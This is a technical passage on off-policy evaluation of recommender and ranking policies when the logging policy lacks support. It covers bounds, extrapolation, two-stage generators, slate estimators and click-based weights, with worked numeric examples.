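IPS estimates the supported part from the log without bias. If every reward lies between $\ell$ and $u$, and the target policy gives a total probability $U$ to unsupported items, the unsupported part lies between $\ell U$ and $uU$. In the example, $U=0.6$ and the target policy's value lies between 0.07 and 0.67. These are a version of the worst-case bounds that the economist Charles Manski proposed in 1990. No method can narrow them without further assumptions, and a larger log only makes the estimates of their endpoints more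 precise. For rewards with no natural maximum, such as revenue, there is no upper bound.

Outside knowledge can shrink the range to 0.07–0.25 if, for example, the platform is confident that no item on this page has a click rate above 0.30. That range still includes the old policy's 0.133, so it doesn't settle whether to launch the new policy.

A policy that shows A, B and C with probabilities 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 is easier to judge. Its value is between 0.185 and 0.235, so it beats the old ranker however users respond to C. Missing support affects a launch decision only if the range of possible values includes the value of the current policy.

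The difference between two new policies may be identifiable when neither value is:

$$V(\pi)-V(\pi')=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid x)-\pi'(a\mid x)\big)\,r(x,a)\Big]$$

An item that both policies show with the same probability does not affect the difference between their values. Suppose a second candidate shows A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The original candidate is better by exactly $0.2\times0.20-0.2\times0.10=0.02$, although each policy's own value is known only to within a range 0.6 wide. IPS gives the correct difference because it omits the same contribution from C for both policies. Self-normalised IPS gives values of 0.175 and 0.125, which overstates the difference as 0.05.

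*Δ-OPE* (2024) builds estimators of such differences on IPS and its extensions. In this example, those estimators can't determine whether either candidate is better than the old ranker, because the old ranker never shows C and both candidates do.

### Assumptions that fill the gap

Sachdeva and colleagues study three responses to missing support. A platform can forbid unsupported items, consider only policies that rarely choose them, or extrapolate rewards to them.

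Forbidding unsupported items means setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest. In the example, the new policy becomes 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and its value is 0.175. Self-normalised IPS gives the same number, so its estimate is correct if the platform will withhold C. The match is exact here because all visitors are alike. In general, self-normalisation rescales once for the whole log, not separately in each context. Withholding C removes any chance of benefiting from it. The platform also has to work out which items the old ranker would have supported each time it serves a page, and after several updates it may have to consult many old rankers.

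If the platform considers only policies that give unsupported items a total probability of at most $\kappa$, the possible error stays below $\kappa$ times the range of rewards. The platform can enforce this limit using only the average weight, without running the old ranker again. This works well for training a new policy, but someone who has to evaluate a particular policy learns only whether it is within the limit.

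Extrapolation fills in a reward for each unsupported item. The cautious choice is the lowest possible reward, which IPS already uses when that reward is zero. Another choice is a reward model's prediction, which the doubly robust estimator uses automatically because it has no records to correct the prediction for unsupported items. Sachdeva and colleagues also propose using the rewards of the items the old ranker showed least often, assuming that items it never showed resemble those it rarely showed.

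| Method | Result in the example | Assumption about C |
|---|---|---|
| IPS, or the lowest possible reward | 0.07 | Nobody clicks on it |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.175 | It does as well as the policy's other choices |
| Forbid unsupported items | 0.175 | The platform will not show it |
| Use the least-shown item | 0.19 | It does as well as B |
| Reward model or doubly robust | 0.07 + 0.6 × prediction | The model's prediction is right |
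| Worst-case bounds | 0.07 to 0.67 | Its click rate is between 0 and 1 |

Sachdeva and colleagues tested these responses on simulated logs made from an image-classification dataset and a credit-card dataset, removing support wherever a logging probability fell below 0.01. They trained policies on the logs and evaluated the policies on complete data. Forbidding unsupported items performed poorly, perhaps because it often removed the best ones. Limiting the policies and using the doubly robust estimator both did well. But when the reward model had fewer input features, the doubly robust results became much worse, while the limited policies, which need no reward model, were unaffected.

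A platform can also look for the missing records in other logs. Langford and colleagues show that if a platform has rotated through several known rankers, and chose which one to run without regard to the context, it can use the combined log to evaluate any policy that picks among those rankers' choices. This works even if each ranker was deterministic, provided that users' responses did not change over the period. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (2020) considers a similar case, in which one batch of data covers items 1, 2 and 3 and the next covers items 1, 2 and 4. If no old ranker showed certain items, the platform can gather new data on just those items, as Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) propose in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*.

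### Bounds from similar users

Between the worst-case bounds and a reward model's single number there is a middle course. Khan and colleagues assume that similar users respond similarly to the same item. Let $\mu(x)$ be an item's click rate among users with features $x$, and let $d$ measure the distance between users. The assumption is that the click rate changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. For a user to whom the old ranker would never have shown the item, this gives

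$$\max_j\big\{\hat\mu(x_j)-L\,d(x,x_j)\big\}\;\le\;\mu(x)\;\le\;\min_j\big\{\hat\mu(x_j)+L\,d(x,x_j)\big\}$$

where $j$ runs over the users to whom it might have shown the item and $\hat\mu$ is a model fitted to their responses.

For example, suppose the old ranker recommends a certain podcast only to users for whom podcasts make up at least half of past plays. Among users at exactly half, the click rate is 0.20. The new ranker also recommends it to users with a podcast share of 0.3. If $L=0.5$, the click rate can change by at most 0.1 over that distance of 0.2, so it must lie between 0.10 and 0.30 for these users. Averaging such bounds over all unsupported choices gives bounds on the policy value. Khan and colleagues prove that, as the log grows, these bounds approach the tightest ones the assumption allows.

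They tested the method on an hour of data from Yahoo's front page, which had shown articles at random to 16,628 visitors. From this they simulated a more selective logging policy that could show any article to visitors with a high value of one feature, but only the more promising half of the articles to everyone else. The target policies could show any article to more visitors, which left between 4.3% and 16.8% of records without support. A reward model alone overestimated these policies' values. With $L=1$ the smoothness bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than the worst-case bounds, and for larger values of $L$ they consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the randomised data.

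Choosing $L$ is difficult. The data can show that a value is too small. In a test on another dataset, the fitted model satisfied the assumption with $L=1$ in 79% of samples of 1,000 records but in only 0.2% of samples of 2,000. No data can show that a value is large enough, since click rates may change faster among the users the old ranker left out. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend finding which values of $L$ would support the decision, then judging whether those values are plausible. In the Yahoo data, for example, one target policy was sure to have a click rate of at least 4.5% if $L$ was no more than 0.5.

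The bounds also become loose when users have many features, because most users are then far from one another. The method compares different users' responses to the same item, so it gives no information about an item that no user has seen.

### Items nobody has seen

For new items, the evaluator has to assume something about how items resemble one another. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of thumbnails that vary in the people they show and in the position and size of the title. A new thumbnail may combine features that have each appeared before but never together.

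Suppose thumbnails of a man get a click rate of 0.05 with the title at the top and 0.08 with it at the bottom, and thumbnails of a woman get 0.06 with the title at the top. If the effects add up, thumbnails of a woman with the title at the bottom should get $0.06+0.03=0.09$. Support now has to hold only for each feature separately, but this assumes that the features do not interact in their effect on the reward. We cannot test that assumption with these data because the fourth combination was never shown. Kishimoto and colleagues relax the assumption by allowing interactions among some features, but the log must then contain the relevant combinations of those features.

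### When the candidate generator changes

In a two-stage recommender, an item outside the candidate pool has a propensity of zero, however much the platform randomises its reranker. If a new candidate generator adds such items to the pool, the log has no support for them under any reranker that might choose them, including the current one. A platform may therefore be unable to evaluate a new generator with a log that works very well for comparing rerankers.

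*CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) proves that scoring generators separately from the reranker, for instance by how many known clicks each generator's pool contains, can lead to arbitrarily large losses. The proof uses one generator that scores best on such a measure but offers only a worthless item, and another that scores lower but offers a valuable one. In a small simulation of this kind, separate scoring chose a system worth 0.21, while every method that considered both stages chose one worth 0.85.

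*Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem at Amazon. With a new generator, the doubly robust estimator's bias comes only from the reward model's errors on the new items. *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms* (London and Joachims) had already bounded the bias of model-based estimators by the reward model's error. It also suggests training that model with methods designed for data that differ from the training set.

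The Amazon team proposes two sets of weights:

- **Intersection weights** use only the items that both generators supply and rescale the target policy's probabilities over them. This amounts to assuming that the new items do as well as the ones carried over. In the three-item example it again gives 0.175, but here the rescaling is only for the evaluation, and the deployed ranker can still show C.
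- **Proxy weights** put each new item in a group with similar old ones. The weight is then the target policy's probability of choosing anything in the group, divided by the logging policy's. If C joins B, the group's weight is $0.9/(1/3)=2.7$ and the estimate is 0.19.

Either set can replace the ordinary weights in the doubly robust estimator. With proxy weights, the reward model only needs to predict how a new item's reward differs from the rewards of the old items in its group, not the new item's exact reward.

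Wang and colleagues tested this on the ZOZOTOWN campaign with 80 items. They deleted 40 items from the random policy's log and estimated the click rate of the Thompson sampling policy, which could still choose all 80. The typical error was 0.13 percentage points for the ordinary doubly robust estimator, 0.075 with intersection weights and 0.070 with proxy weights. These errors are large relative to the random policy's click rate of 0.35%. With proxy weights, almost all of the error was bias, which more data would not remove. Training the reward model on differences between items in the same group reduced the error further, to 0.046 points in a separate comparison.

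In another test, they deleted items at random. Proxy weights had the lowest error at every level of deletion, but their error was smaller with 30% of the items left than with 90%, so the results seem to depend heavily on which items are missing. The missing items in these tests also differ from those a new generator would add. A new generator adds items because it scores them differently from the old one, so they may resemble the old items less than randomly deleted items do.

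### Choosing a policy by how well the log supports it

Chapagain approaches the problem as one of selection. The platform has a fixed set of generator–reranker combinations and wants to choose one that is both valuable and well supported. Let $\pi(g,a\mid x)$ be the probability that a combination uses generator $g$ and then shows item $a$. Its support burden is

$$B(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{g,a}\frac{\pi(g,a\mid x)^2}{\pi_0(g,a\mid x)}\Big]$$

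This is the mean square of the importance weights, and the variance of IPS is at most $B(\pi)/n$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The old policy has a burden of 1. In the earlier three-item example with full support, the new policy's burden was 3.92. CASP chooses the policy with the highest value of

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)-\lambda\,\hat B(\pi)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much estimated value the platform will give up for better support.

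The definition requires support for each pair of generator and item, which is stricter than necessary if users respond only to the item, regardless of which generator supplied it. The penalty also stays the same however long the log is. With $\lambda=0.05$, the new policy in the earlier example would score $0.25-0.20=0.05$ and the old one $0.15-0.05=0.10$. The rule would therefore keep the old ranker even with unlimited data showing that the new one was better. Chapagain found this form of the penalty too strict in the harder simulations, and the main results use a normalised burden.

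In those simulations, choosing by the doubly robust estimate alone gave an average value of 0.718 and a burden of 31.3. CASP gave a slightly lower value, 0.715, but its choices were easier to evaluate, with a burden of 26.8. A rival two-stage method had the highest value, 0.722, and a burden of 38.7.

The other test used real film ratings from MovieLens, but Chapagain constructed the generators and logging probabilities. A rating of at least 4 counted as a reward. The last column below gives reference values from the study's own reconstruction of the rewards.

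| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Probability outside the support | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.775 | none | 0.474 |
| Choice by doubly robust estimate alone | 0.888 | 66% | 0.442 |
| CASP's choice | 0.831 | under 0.1% | 0.453 |

Selecting by the doubly robust estimate alone led to a policy that made about two-thirds of its choices outside the support, where the estimate depends entirely on the reward model. That policy still had a larger effective sample size than the one CASP selected, 352 against 213. CASP rejected the unsupported policy, but by the reference values, the one it selected was worse than both the logging policy and choosing at random, which scored 0.494. The reference values may also be unreliable, since they differ from the estimates by 0.3 even for the logging policy, whose weights are all 1. The test shows that CASP can screen out unsupported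 policies, but not that it finds better ones.

Every positive penalty $\lambda$ that Chapagain tried in this test, from 0.01 to 0.2, led to almost the same burden and estimated value. A simple limit on the unsupported probability might have worked as well.

### Histories the old policy produced

A sequential recommender's context includes the user's history. Even with full support and correct propensities, the log contains only the histories users built up under the old ranker. Under the new ranker, users will see different items and build up different histories.

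Suppose a platform has two kinds of item, and the click rate depends on what the user saw on the previous visit.

| Shown now | Click rate after a regular item | Click rate after clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Regular item | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Clickbait | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The old ranker shows clickbait on a random 10% of visits, so 90% of the logged visits follow a regular item. Evaluating one request at a time gives a click rate of $0.9\times0.30+0.1\times0.15=0.285$ for "always show clickbait" and 0.19 for "always show regular items". After deployment, every visit but the first would follow an item of the same kind, and the click rates would be 0.15 for clickbait and 0.20 for regular items. The evaluation therefore ranks the wrong policy higher, although it correctly estimates what would happen if the platform changed its choice on a single visit.

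To account for the change in histories, the evaluator can weight whole sessions. The weight of a session is the product of the weights of its steps:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

where $h_t$ is the history at step $t$. This corrects for the histories as well as the choices, but the weights soon become extreme. If each step has a mean square weight of 3.92, as in the earlier three-item example, and the steps are independent, the mean square for ten steps is $3.92^{10}$, or about 850,000. A million sessions would then have an effective sample size of about 1. Reaching the 2,550 that 10,000 single visits gave would take more than two billion sessions.

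The evaluator can weight fewer steps by assuming that only recent ones matter. Weights over two steps have a mean square of about 15, so 10,000 sessions would still give an effective sample size of about 650. Two steps are enough in the clickbait example because only the previous item affects the click rate. With real users, the evaluator has to guess how far back the effects go.

An evaluator can also model how users respond over time, but the model's errors may build up from step to step. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* adapted the doubly robust estimator to sequences of decisions. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, build on that version and report mean squared errors often orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier methods. Even with these methods, an evaluator who has only two-week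 histories cannot estimate how users would respond after three months with the new ranker without assuming that the effects of the first two weeks continue.

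## How is a whole ranked list evaluated, and what if the logger never randomised?

The examples so far had one item per visit. Most recommenders fill several slots at once, so the action is an ordered list, and the number of possible lists grows quickly with the number of slots. A page with four slots and a pool of 20 items has $20\times19\times18\times17=116{,}280$ possible lists.

Suppose the platform shows its default list on 95% of visits and a uniformly random list on the other 5%. Any list other than the default then has a propensity of $0.05/116{,}280$, or about 4.3 in ten million. If a new ranker always shows one such list, a log of a million visits probably contains no record of it, and any record would have a weight of 2.3 million. But each item appears in each slot with a probability of at least $0.05/20$, or 1 in 400, so the same log should contain about 2,500 or more showings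 of every item in every slot.

IPS for whole lists multiplies each record's total reward by the ratio of list probabilities:

$$\hat V_{\text{list}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(A_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(A_i\mid x_i)}\sum_{k=1}^K r_{i,k}$$

where $A_i$ is the logged list and $r_{i,k}$ the reward from slot $k$. This needs no assumption about how users read a page, but the old ranker must have had some chance of showing every list the new one might show. To get smaller weights, the evaluator has to assume that the reward in one slot doesn't depend on everything else on the page.

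### Each slot on its own

Suppose the reward from an item depends only on the item and its slot. Li, Muthukrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Offline Evaluation of Ranking Policies with Click Models*, use this assumption to weight each slot separately:

$$\hat V_{\text{slot}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{\pi(a_{i,k},k\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_{i,k},k\mid x_i)}\,r_{i,k}$$

Here $\pi(a,k\mid x)$ is the total probability of all lists that have item $a$ in slot $k$. The old ranker must have had some chance of putting each item in any slot where the new one might put it, but the rest of the list can differ. In the four-slot example, the largest weight falls from 2.3 million to 400. Li and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds and both estimators are clipped at the same cap, the slot-by-slot version has no more downward bias than the list version.

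The assumption fails when items compete. Suppose two podcasts cover the same news, and each has a click rate of 0.10 when it appears without the other. Most listeners want only one of them, so a page with both still gets 0.10 clicks in total. If the old ranker rarely showed them together, the estimate for the page with both would be almost 0.20.

Li and colleagues also point out that the old ranker's unweighted average number of clicks is hard to beat as an estimate when users respond similarly to different rankers. An evaluator should therefore check that a weighted estimate improves on this average.

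### Reading from the top

A weaker assumption is that users read downwards, so the reward in slot $k$ can depend on the items above it but not on those below. Tanaka and colleagues describe an estimator from 2020 based on this "cascade" assumption. It weights each reward by the probability of the list down to that point:

$$w_{i,k}=\frac{\pi(a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,k}\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,k}\mid x_i)}$$

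The old ranker must have had some chance of producing every opening sequence the new one might produce. The table gives the weights in the four-slot example for a new ranker that always shows the same list, one that differs from the default in every slot.

| Slot | Whole-list weight | Top-down weight | Separate-slot weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,325,600 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 2,325,600 | 7,600 | 400 |
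| 3 | 2,325,600 | 136,800 | 400 |
| 4 | 2,325,600 | 2,325,600 | 400 |

The weight for the last slot is as large as the weight for the whole list, so the cascade assumption helps most when rewards are concentrated near the top. The assumption fails if users look ahead before choosing. For example, a much cheaper version of the same product in slot 3 can take clicks away from slot 1.

### Users who read differently

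People don't all read a page the same way. Someone on a phone may see one item at a time, while someone on a large screen compares a whole row. The weights can allow for this. Let $c$ be a user's way of reading, and let $S_k(c)$ be the set of slots whose items affect the reward in slot $k$ for that kind of user. The weight is then

$$w_{i,k}=\frac{\pi\big(A_i[S_k(c_i)]\mid x_i\big)}{\pi_0\big(A_i[S_k(c_i)]\mid x_i\big)}$$

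where $A[S]$ means the items in the slots belonging to $S$. If $S_k(c)$ contains only slot $k$, this is the separate-slot weight. If it contains slots 1 to $k$, it is the top-down weight, and if it contains every slot, it is the whole-list weight. The old ranker needs to have had some chance of showing each combination of items in $S_k(c)$ that the new one might show to that kind of user.

The evaluator can then keep the large weights for users who need them, but has to know how each user reads, preferably from something fixed before the page loads, such as the device. The method fails if the list changes how people read, as when a poor item at the top makes someone scroll down and compare. An evaluator who is unsure how a user reads can include more slots in the weight than necessary. Top-down weights, for instance, are still unbiased for users who consider each item separately, but the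 estimate is noisier.

### One reward for the whole page

Some rewards belong to the page and not to any slot. A search engine may record only how long a user took to find something useful. Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, in *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation*, assume that the expected page reward is a sum of contributions, one from each slot:

$$r(x,A)=\sum_{k=1}^K\phi_x(a_k,k)$$

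The platform doesn't observe the contributions $\phi_x$, and they can differ in any way from one context to another. Suppose a news page has four sections, and the old policy fills each one independently from its own 20 articles. The estimator is then

$$\hat V_{\text{PI}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\Big(\sum_{k=1}^K w_{i,k}-K+1\Big)$$

where $w_{i,k}$ is the separate-slot weight. To see why this works, take two slots. Weighting the page reward by slot 1's weight gives the new policy's contribution from slot 1 plus the old policy's from slot 2. Weighting it by slot 2's weight does the reverse. Adding the two and subtracting the old policy's average reward leaves the new policy's contributions from both slots.

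If the old policy chose articles uniformly and the new one always shows the same page, IPS gives a weight of 160,000 to an exact match and 0 to every other page. The additive estimator gives 77 to an exact match, 17 to a page that matches in one slot and −3 to a page with no matches. The usual formula gives 160,000 records an effective sample size of about 2,080 under the additive estimator and 1 under IPS.

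The slots in a ranked list are not independent, because an item can appear only once. The general version therefore uses a matrix $\Gamma$, whose entries are the probabilities that the old ranker shows each pair of item–slot combinations together. The multiplier for list $A$ becomes $q_\pi^\top\Gamma^\dagger\mathbf 1_A$, where $\mathbf 1_A$ marks the item–slot combinations in the list and $q_\pi$ contains the probability of each item–slot combination under the new policy. The method is called the pseudoinverse estimator after $\Gamma^\dagger$, the pseudoinverse of $\Gamma$, which exists even when $\Gamma$ has no ordinary inverse. If the log includes a small share of uniformly random lists, the amount of data the estimator needs grows with the number of slots times the number of items, whereas for IPS it grows exponentially with the number of slots.

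Swaminathan and colleagues' proof requires that the old policy could have shown every list the new policy might show, which is more than additivity needs. Under additivity, if a two-slot page earns 3 with items A and C, 5 with A and D, and 4 with B and C, then B and D must earn $5+4-3=6$, even if the old policy never showed them together.

Additivity fails when the reward is whether a visitor played anything, because a second documentary adds little for someone who has already found one to watch. Time to success has a similar problem, since a good first result makes the later ones irrelevant. Even so, in Swaminathan and colleagues' tests on data from a commercial search engine, the pseudoinverse estimator had the lowest error for time to success at moderate log sizes. IPS was too noisy, and a reward model was biased.

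### Self-normalising each slot

Self-normalisation also works for lists. The separate-slot weights have an expected value of 1 in every slot, so London, Buchholz and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking*, divide by the sum of the weights slot by slot:

$$\hat V=\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{\sum_i w_{i,k}\,r_{i,k}}{\sum_i w_{i,k}}$$

Their alternative divides the whole estimate by the average weight across all slots and records. Both versions need the same support as the separate-slot estimator, and each has bias at most of order $K/n$.

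In simulations with logs of 10,000 records or more, the slot-by-slot version had the lowest error of any method that a platform could use. As the log grew, errors stopped falling for the clipped estimators and for estimators that used a wrong estimate of how likely users are to look at each slot.

### Examination probability and propensity

An item in slot 4 may get few clicks because people dislike it or because they never look that far down. The position-based model separates the two explanations by writing the click probability as

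$$P(\text{click on } a \text{ in slot } k)=\mu(a\mid x)\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the examination probability, the chance that a user looks at slot $k$, and $\mu(a\mid x)$ is the chance of a click if they do.

Many papers call the examination probability $p_k$ a propensity, but this report uses "propensity" for a probability set by the platform's software, which the platform can record exactly. The examination probability depends on users' behaviour and must be estimated. If the platform always shows the same list, each item has a propensity of 1 for its slot, but the examination probability of slot 4 might be 0.4.

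For the position-based model, Li and colleagues derive the weight

$$w(a\mid x)=\frac{\sum_k p_k\,\pi(a,k\mid x)}{\sum_k p_k\,\pi_0(a,k\mid x)}$$

The old ranker now only needs to have shown the item in some slot that users sometimes look at, but errors in $p_k$ bias the estimate. Suppose the old ranker always put an item in slot 4, the new one always puts it first, and the examination probabilities are 0.43 and 1. The correct weight is 2.33. If the evaluator uses 0.35 for slot 4, the weight becomes 2.86 and the predicted clicks are 23% too high, however long the log is. The model is also wrong if examination depends on the item as well as the slot, for example if users notice an eye-catching picture anywhere on the page but a plain one only in a top slot.

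Platforms can estimate $p_k$ by swapping items between slots at random, but experiments are often scarce. The travel site Viator tried using a language model instead. Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025), in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, had GPT-4o-mini score how well each result matched its search, from 0 to 100. They then compared click rates between slots for results with the same score $s$:

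$$p_k\approx\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{P(\text{click}\mid s,\text{slot }k)}{P(\text{click}\mid s,\text{slot }1)}$$

where $S$ is the set of possible scores. This sets the first slot's examination probability to 1, which does no harm in the position-based weight because a common factor cancels. The more important assumption is that, among results with the same score, those near the top are no more relevant than those further down.

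The estimates from 8,439 searches between March and May 2025 reflected Viator's grid layout. Estimated examination fell more steeply from the first column to the second than from the third to the fourth. In the second row, it rose by about 10% from the third cell to the fourth, which is at the edge of the screen. A formula in which attention always declines with rank would miss this rise.

Petrov and colleagues checked the relevance assumption by repeating the calculation for high, medium and lower scores, and the three curves almost coincided. This gives the assumption some support, but the curves would also coincide if the production ranker used information the language model lacked, such as past bookings, and that information made the top results more relevant by a similar factor at every score. All three curves would then exaggerate the decline in attention. Viator had not yet tested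 the estimates on live traffic.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (Takahashi, Maru and Shoji, 2025) uses both kinds of probability in one estimator. In its model, each slot has a reward, but the platform records it only some of the time, and less often for lower slots. The estimator multiplies each recorded reward by an importance weight and divides by the probability of recording it. In the simulation with the strongest position effects, this reduced the mean squared error by about 88% compared with ignoring the missing rewards. That simulation used rough average recording probabilities, because dividing by the true ones made the estimates noisier.

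Dividing by an examination probability estimates the total reward if users looked at every slot. Users will still overlook the lower slots after the new ranker launches, so to estimate expected clicks, the evaluator should use the position-based weight, which has examination probabilities in both the numerator and the denominator.

### Between separate slots and a shared curve

Separate-slot weights are noisy, and position-based weights are biased when the examination curve is wrong. Knyazev, Bellini and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Position-Based Model*, look for a compromise with the weight

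$$w(a,k)=\sum_{j=1}^K\frac{F(j,k)\,\pi(a,j)\,p_j}{\sum_{k'}F(j,k')\,\pi_0(a,k')\,p_{k'}}$$

where $F(j,k)$ sets how much the clicks logged in slot $k$ count towards the prediction for slot $j$. If $F$ is 1 when $j=k$ and 0 otherwise, this is the separate-slot weight. If $F$ is 1 everywhere, it is the position-based weight. The method chooses $F$ to minimise an estimate of the total error, given how wrong the evaluator thinks each $p_k$ might be.

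Knyazev and colleagues tested the new method on two public search datasets with simulated clicks. When the examination curve was correct, the ordinary position-based estimator had the lowest error. When the curve was wrong, that estimator became less accurate, while the new method remained accurate in most settings. For one curve that overstated attention to the lower slots, the new method's mean squared error was less than a sixth of an earlier compromise method's, even with the earlier method tuned as well as possible. The new method did worst with little data and a nearly deterministic old ranker, as is the case on many platforms.

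The main tests also set the method's error allowance for each $p_k$ to 1.5 times the true error. A platform wouldn't know the true error, but the results held up when the allowance was moderately wrong.

### A ranker that never randomised

Many large platforms show the top-scoring list every time because randomising over so many lists is inefficient and risky. All the propensities are then 0 or 1, and the list, top-down and separate-slot estimators can use only the parts of the new list that match the old one. Tanaka and colleagues propose using the randomness of users' clicks instead, in a setting where the reward, such as a purchase, follows a click.

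In their example, the old ranker always shows items A, B and C in that order. The new ranker chooses among five orders, and the table gives the probability that a user clicks on each item in each order.

| Order | Probability under the new ranker | Click on A | Click on B | Click on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B, A, C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
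| B, C, A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The evaluator first averages each item's column of click probabilities over the new ranker's orders. Item C, for example, gets $0.1\times0.2+0.3\times0.6+0.3\times0.5+0.1\times0.5+0.2\times0.4=0.48$ clicks per visit. The old ranker's click probability for C is 0.2, so C's weight is $0.48/0.2=2.4$. B's weight is $0.39/0.5=0.78$. Tanaka and colleagues report a weight of 0.69 for A, but the click probabilities in their table give $0.47/0.8=0.59$.

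The estimator then multiplies each logged reward by its item's weight:

$$\hat V_{\text{click}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a w_i(a)\,C_i(a)R_i(a)$$

where $w_i(a)$ is the weight of item $a$ in the context of visit $i$, $C_i(a)$ is 1 if the user clicked on it and 0 otherwise, and $R_i(a)$ is the reward that followed.

Suppose a click on A leads to an average of 10 euros in sales, a click on B to 20 and a click on C to 30. The old ranker earns $8+10+6=24$ euros per visit, and the new one would earn 26.9. With unlimited data, the estimators give:

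| Estimator | Estimated sales per visit |
|---|---|
| Whole-list IPS | 2.4 |
| Top-down weights | 4.8 |
| Separate-slot weights | 8.6 |
| Click-based weights | 26.9 |

Tanaka and colleagues prove that the click-based estimator is unbiased under two conditions:

- Every item that users might click on under the new ranker must have had some chance of a click under the old one.
- The average reward after a click must depend only on the user and the item, and not on the rest of the list.

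If the second condition holds, an item's average sales under the old ranker equal its click probability times its sales per click. Multiplying those sales by the weight replaces the old ranker's click probability with the new ranker's. The condition fails if people click on two similar products and buy only one.

The proof also assumes that clicking and spending are unrelated among users with the same recorded features. But determined shoppers may scroll further and spend more. Moving an item from slot 3 to slot 1 would then attract more clicks from casual shoppers, and sales per click would fall.

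A doubly robust version adds a model of the reward after a click. It has the same bias and, if the model is reasonably accurate, lower variance.

### What the click model has to supply

The calculation above used the true click probabilities for all five orders, but the log contains only one of those orders. The evaluator can learn from the log that 20% of users click on C in third place, but needs a model to estimate how many would click on it in first or second place.

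Suppose the model predicts that C will get 0.38 clicks per visit under the new ranker when the true rate is 0.48. The estimate falls from 26.9 to 23.9 euros, just below the old ranker's 24, so the platform keeps the worse ranker. The platform could not discover the mistake from data logged under the old order, however much it collected.

The position-based model has the same gap. If an item always appears in slot 3 and has a click rate of 0.10, its appeal might be 0.20 with an examination probability of 0.5, or 0.125 with an examination probability of 0.8. Moving it to a slot that everyone looks at would give a click rate of 0.20 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. The evaluator can tell these cases apart only by comparing users who saw similar items in different slots, as Viator did, or by running an experiment.

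The random variation in clicks therefore adds little independent information when the reward is the click itself. Every $R_i(a)$ is then 1, and if the model correctly predicts clicks under the old ranker, the estimator's expected value is the model's prediction for the new ranker, as with the direct method. The log adds independent information mainly when the reward depends on what happens after the click, such as how much people bought or watched, because it records those amounts.

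Li and colleagues' position-based weight from 2018 is defined even when the old ranker is completely deterministic, provided the new ranker only moves items between slots that users look at. Tanaka and colleagues later described their click-based estimator as, to their knowledge, the first to achieve low bias in this case. When clicks follow the position-based model, their weight equals the 2018 one, because the item's appeal $\mu(a\mid x)$ cancels. Their estimator is more general because it allows an item's click probability to depend on the whole list, and it also covers rewards that follow a click.

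### The evidence for click-based weights

In the default simulation, Tanaka and colleagues used 1,000 records and a page with six slots for six items, so both rankers showed every item and the support condition for clicks was easy to meet. They estimated the click probabilities with a small neural network and averaged the results over 100 runs. The click-based estimator had a lower error than the list, top-down and separate-slot estimators at every log size from 500 to 4,000, and did almost as well as a version given the true click probabilities.

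They also varied the share of users who always got the top-scoring list from 7% to 93%. The click-based estimator had a large advantage when most users got a fixed list, but the separate-slot estimator did just as well when most lists were random.

Another test used each estimator to choose between the old ranker and a new one that was better on average. The three older estimators never favoured the new ranker, because they assign zero value to lists the old ranker never showed. The click-based estimator had the highest accuracy at every log size. But since the new ranker was the right choice, a method that always overestimated new rankers would have looked excellent in this test.

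In the test on KuaiRec, the video dataset with almost complete feedback, both rankers were deterministic and filled six slots from ten items, so the new ranker could show up to four items that the old one had left out. The click-based estimator again had the lowest error, but it was noticeably biased, which Tanaka and colleagues attribute to the missing support.

The viewing data were real, but the clicks were simulated, and an item's click probability was the same in every slot. With correct click probabilities, any item that both rankers showed would have a weight of 1, and the estimator would add up the rewards from only those items. A simpler estimator by Li and colleagues, which assumes that slots make no difference, would do the same. So the test doesn't show whether a click model can predict what happens when a real platform reorders a page.

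The main comparisons all omitted the position-based estimator and the direct method, the obvious alternatives when the old ranker is deterministic. The three estimators they included lack support by design. The results therefore show that click-based weights are better than weights that are unusable on such a log, but not that they are the best choice for it.

### Reordering the page or adding to it

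A reranker that only reorders the items already on the page is easier to evaluate, because every item has a record of clicks and the evaluator needs to model only how those clicks change with the order. The evaluator can also work out how wrong the model would have to be to change the decision. In the three-item example, if the predictions for A and B are right, the new ranker is better as long as C gets more than 0.383 clicks per visit. The evaluator can then try several plausible examination curves to see whether any puts C below that level. Small moves, such as from slot 3 to slot 2, usually leave less room for error than moves from the bottom of the page to the top.

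If a reranker brings in an item that the logged page didn't show, the click-based estimator counts that item's reward as zero, because the user had no chance to click on it. This can happen even when the reranker uses the same candidate pool, since the pool may contain 200 items when the page shows only six.

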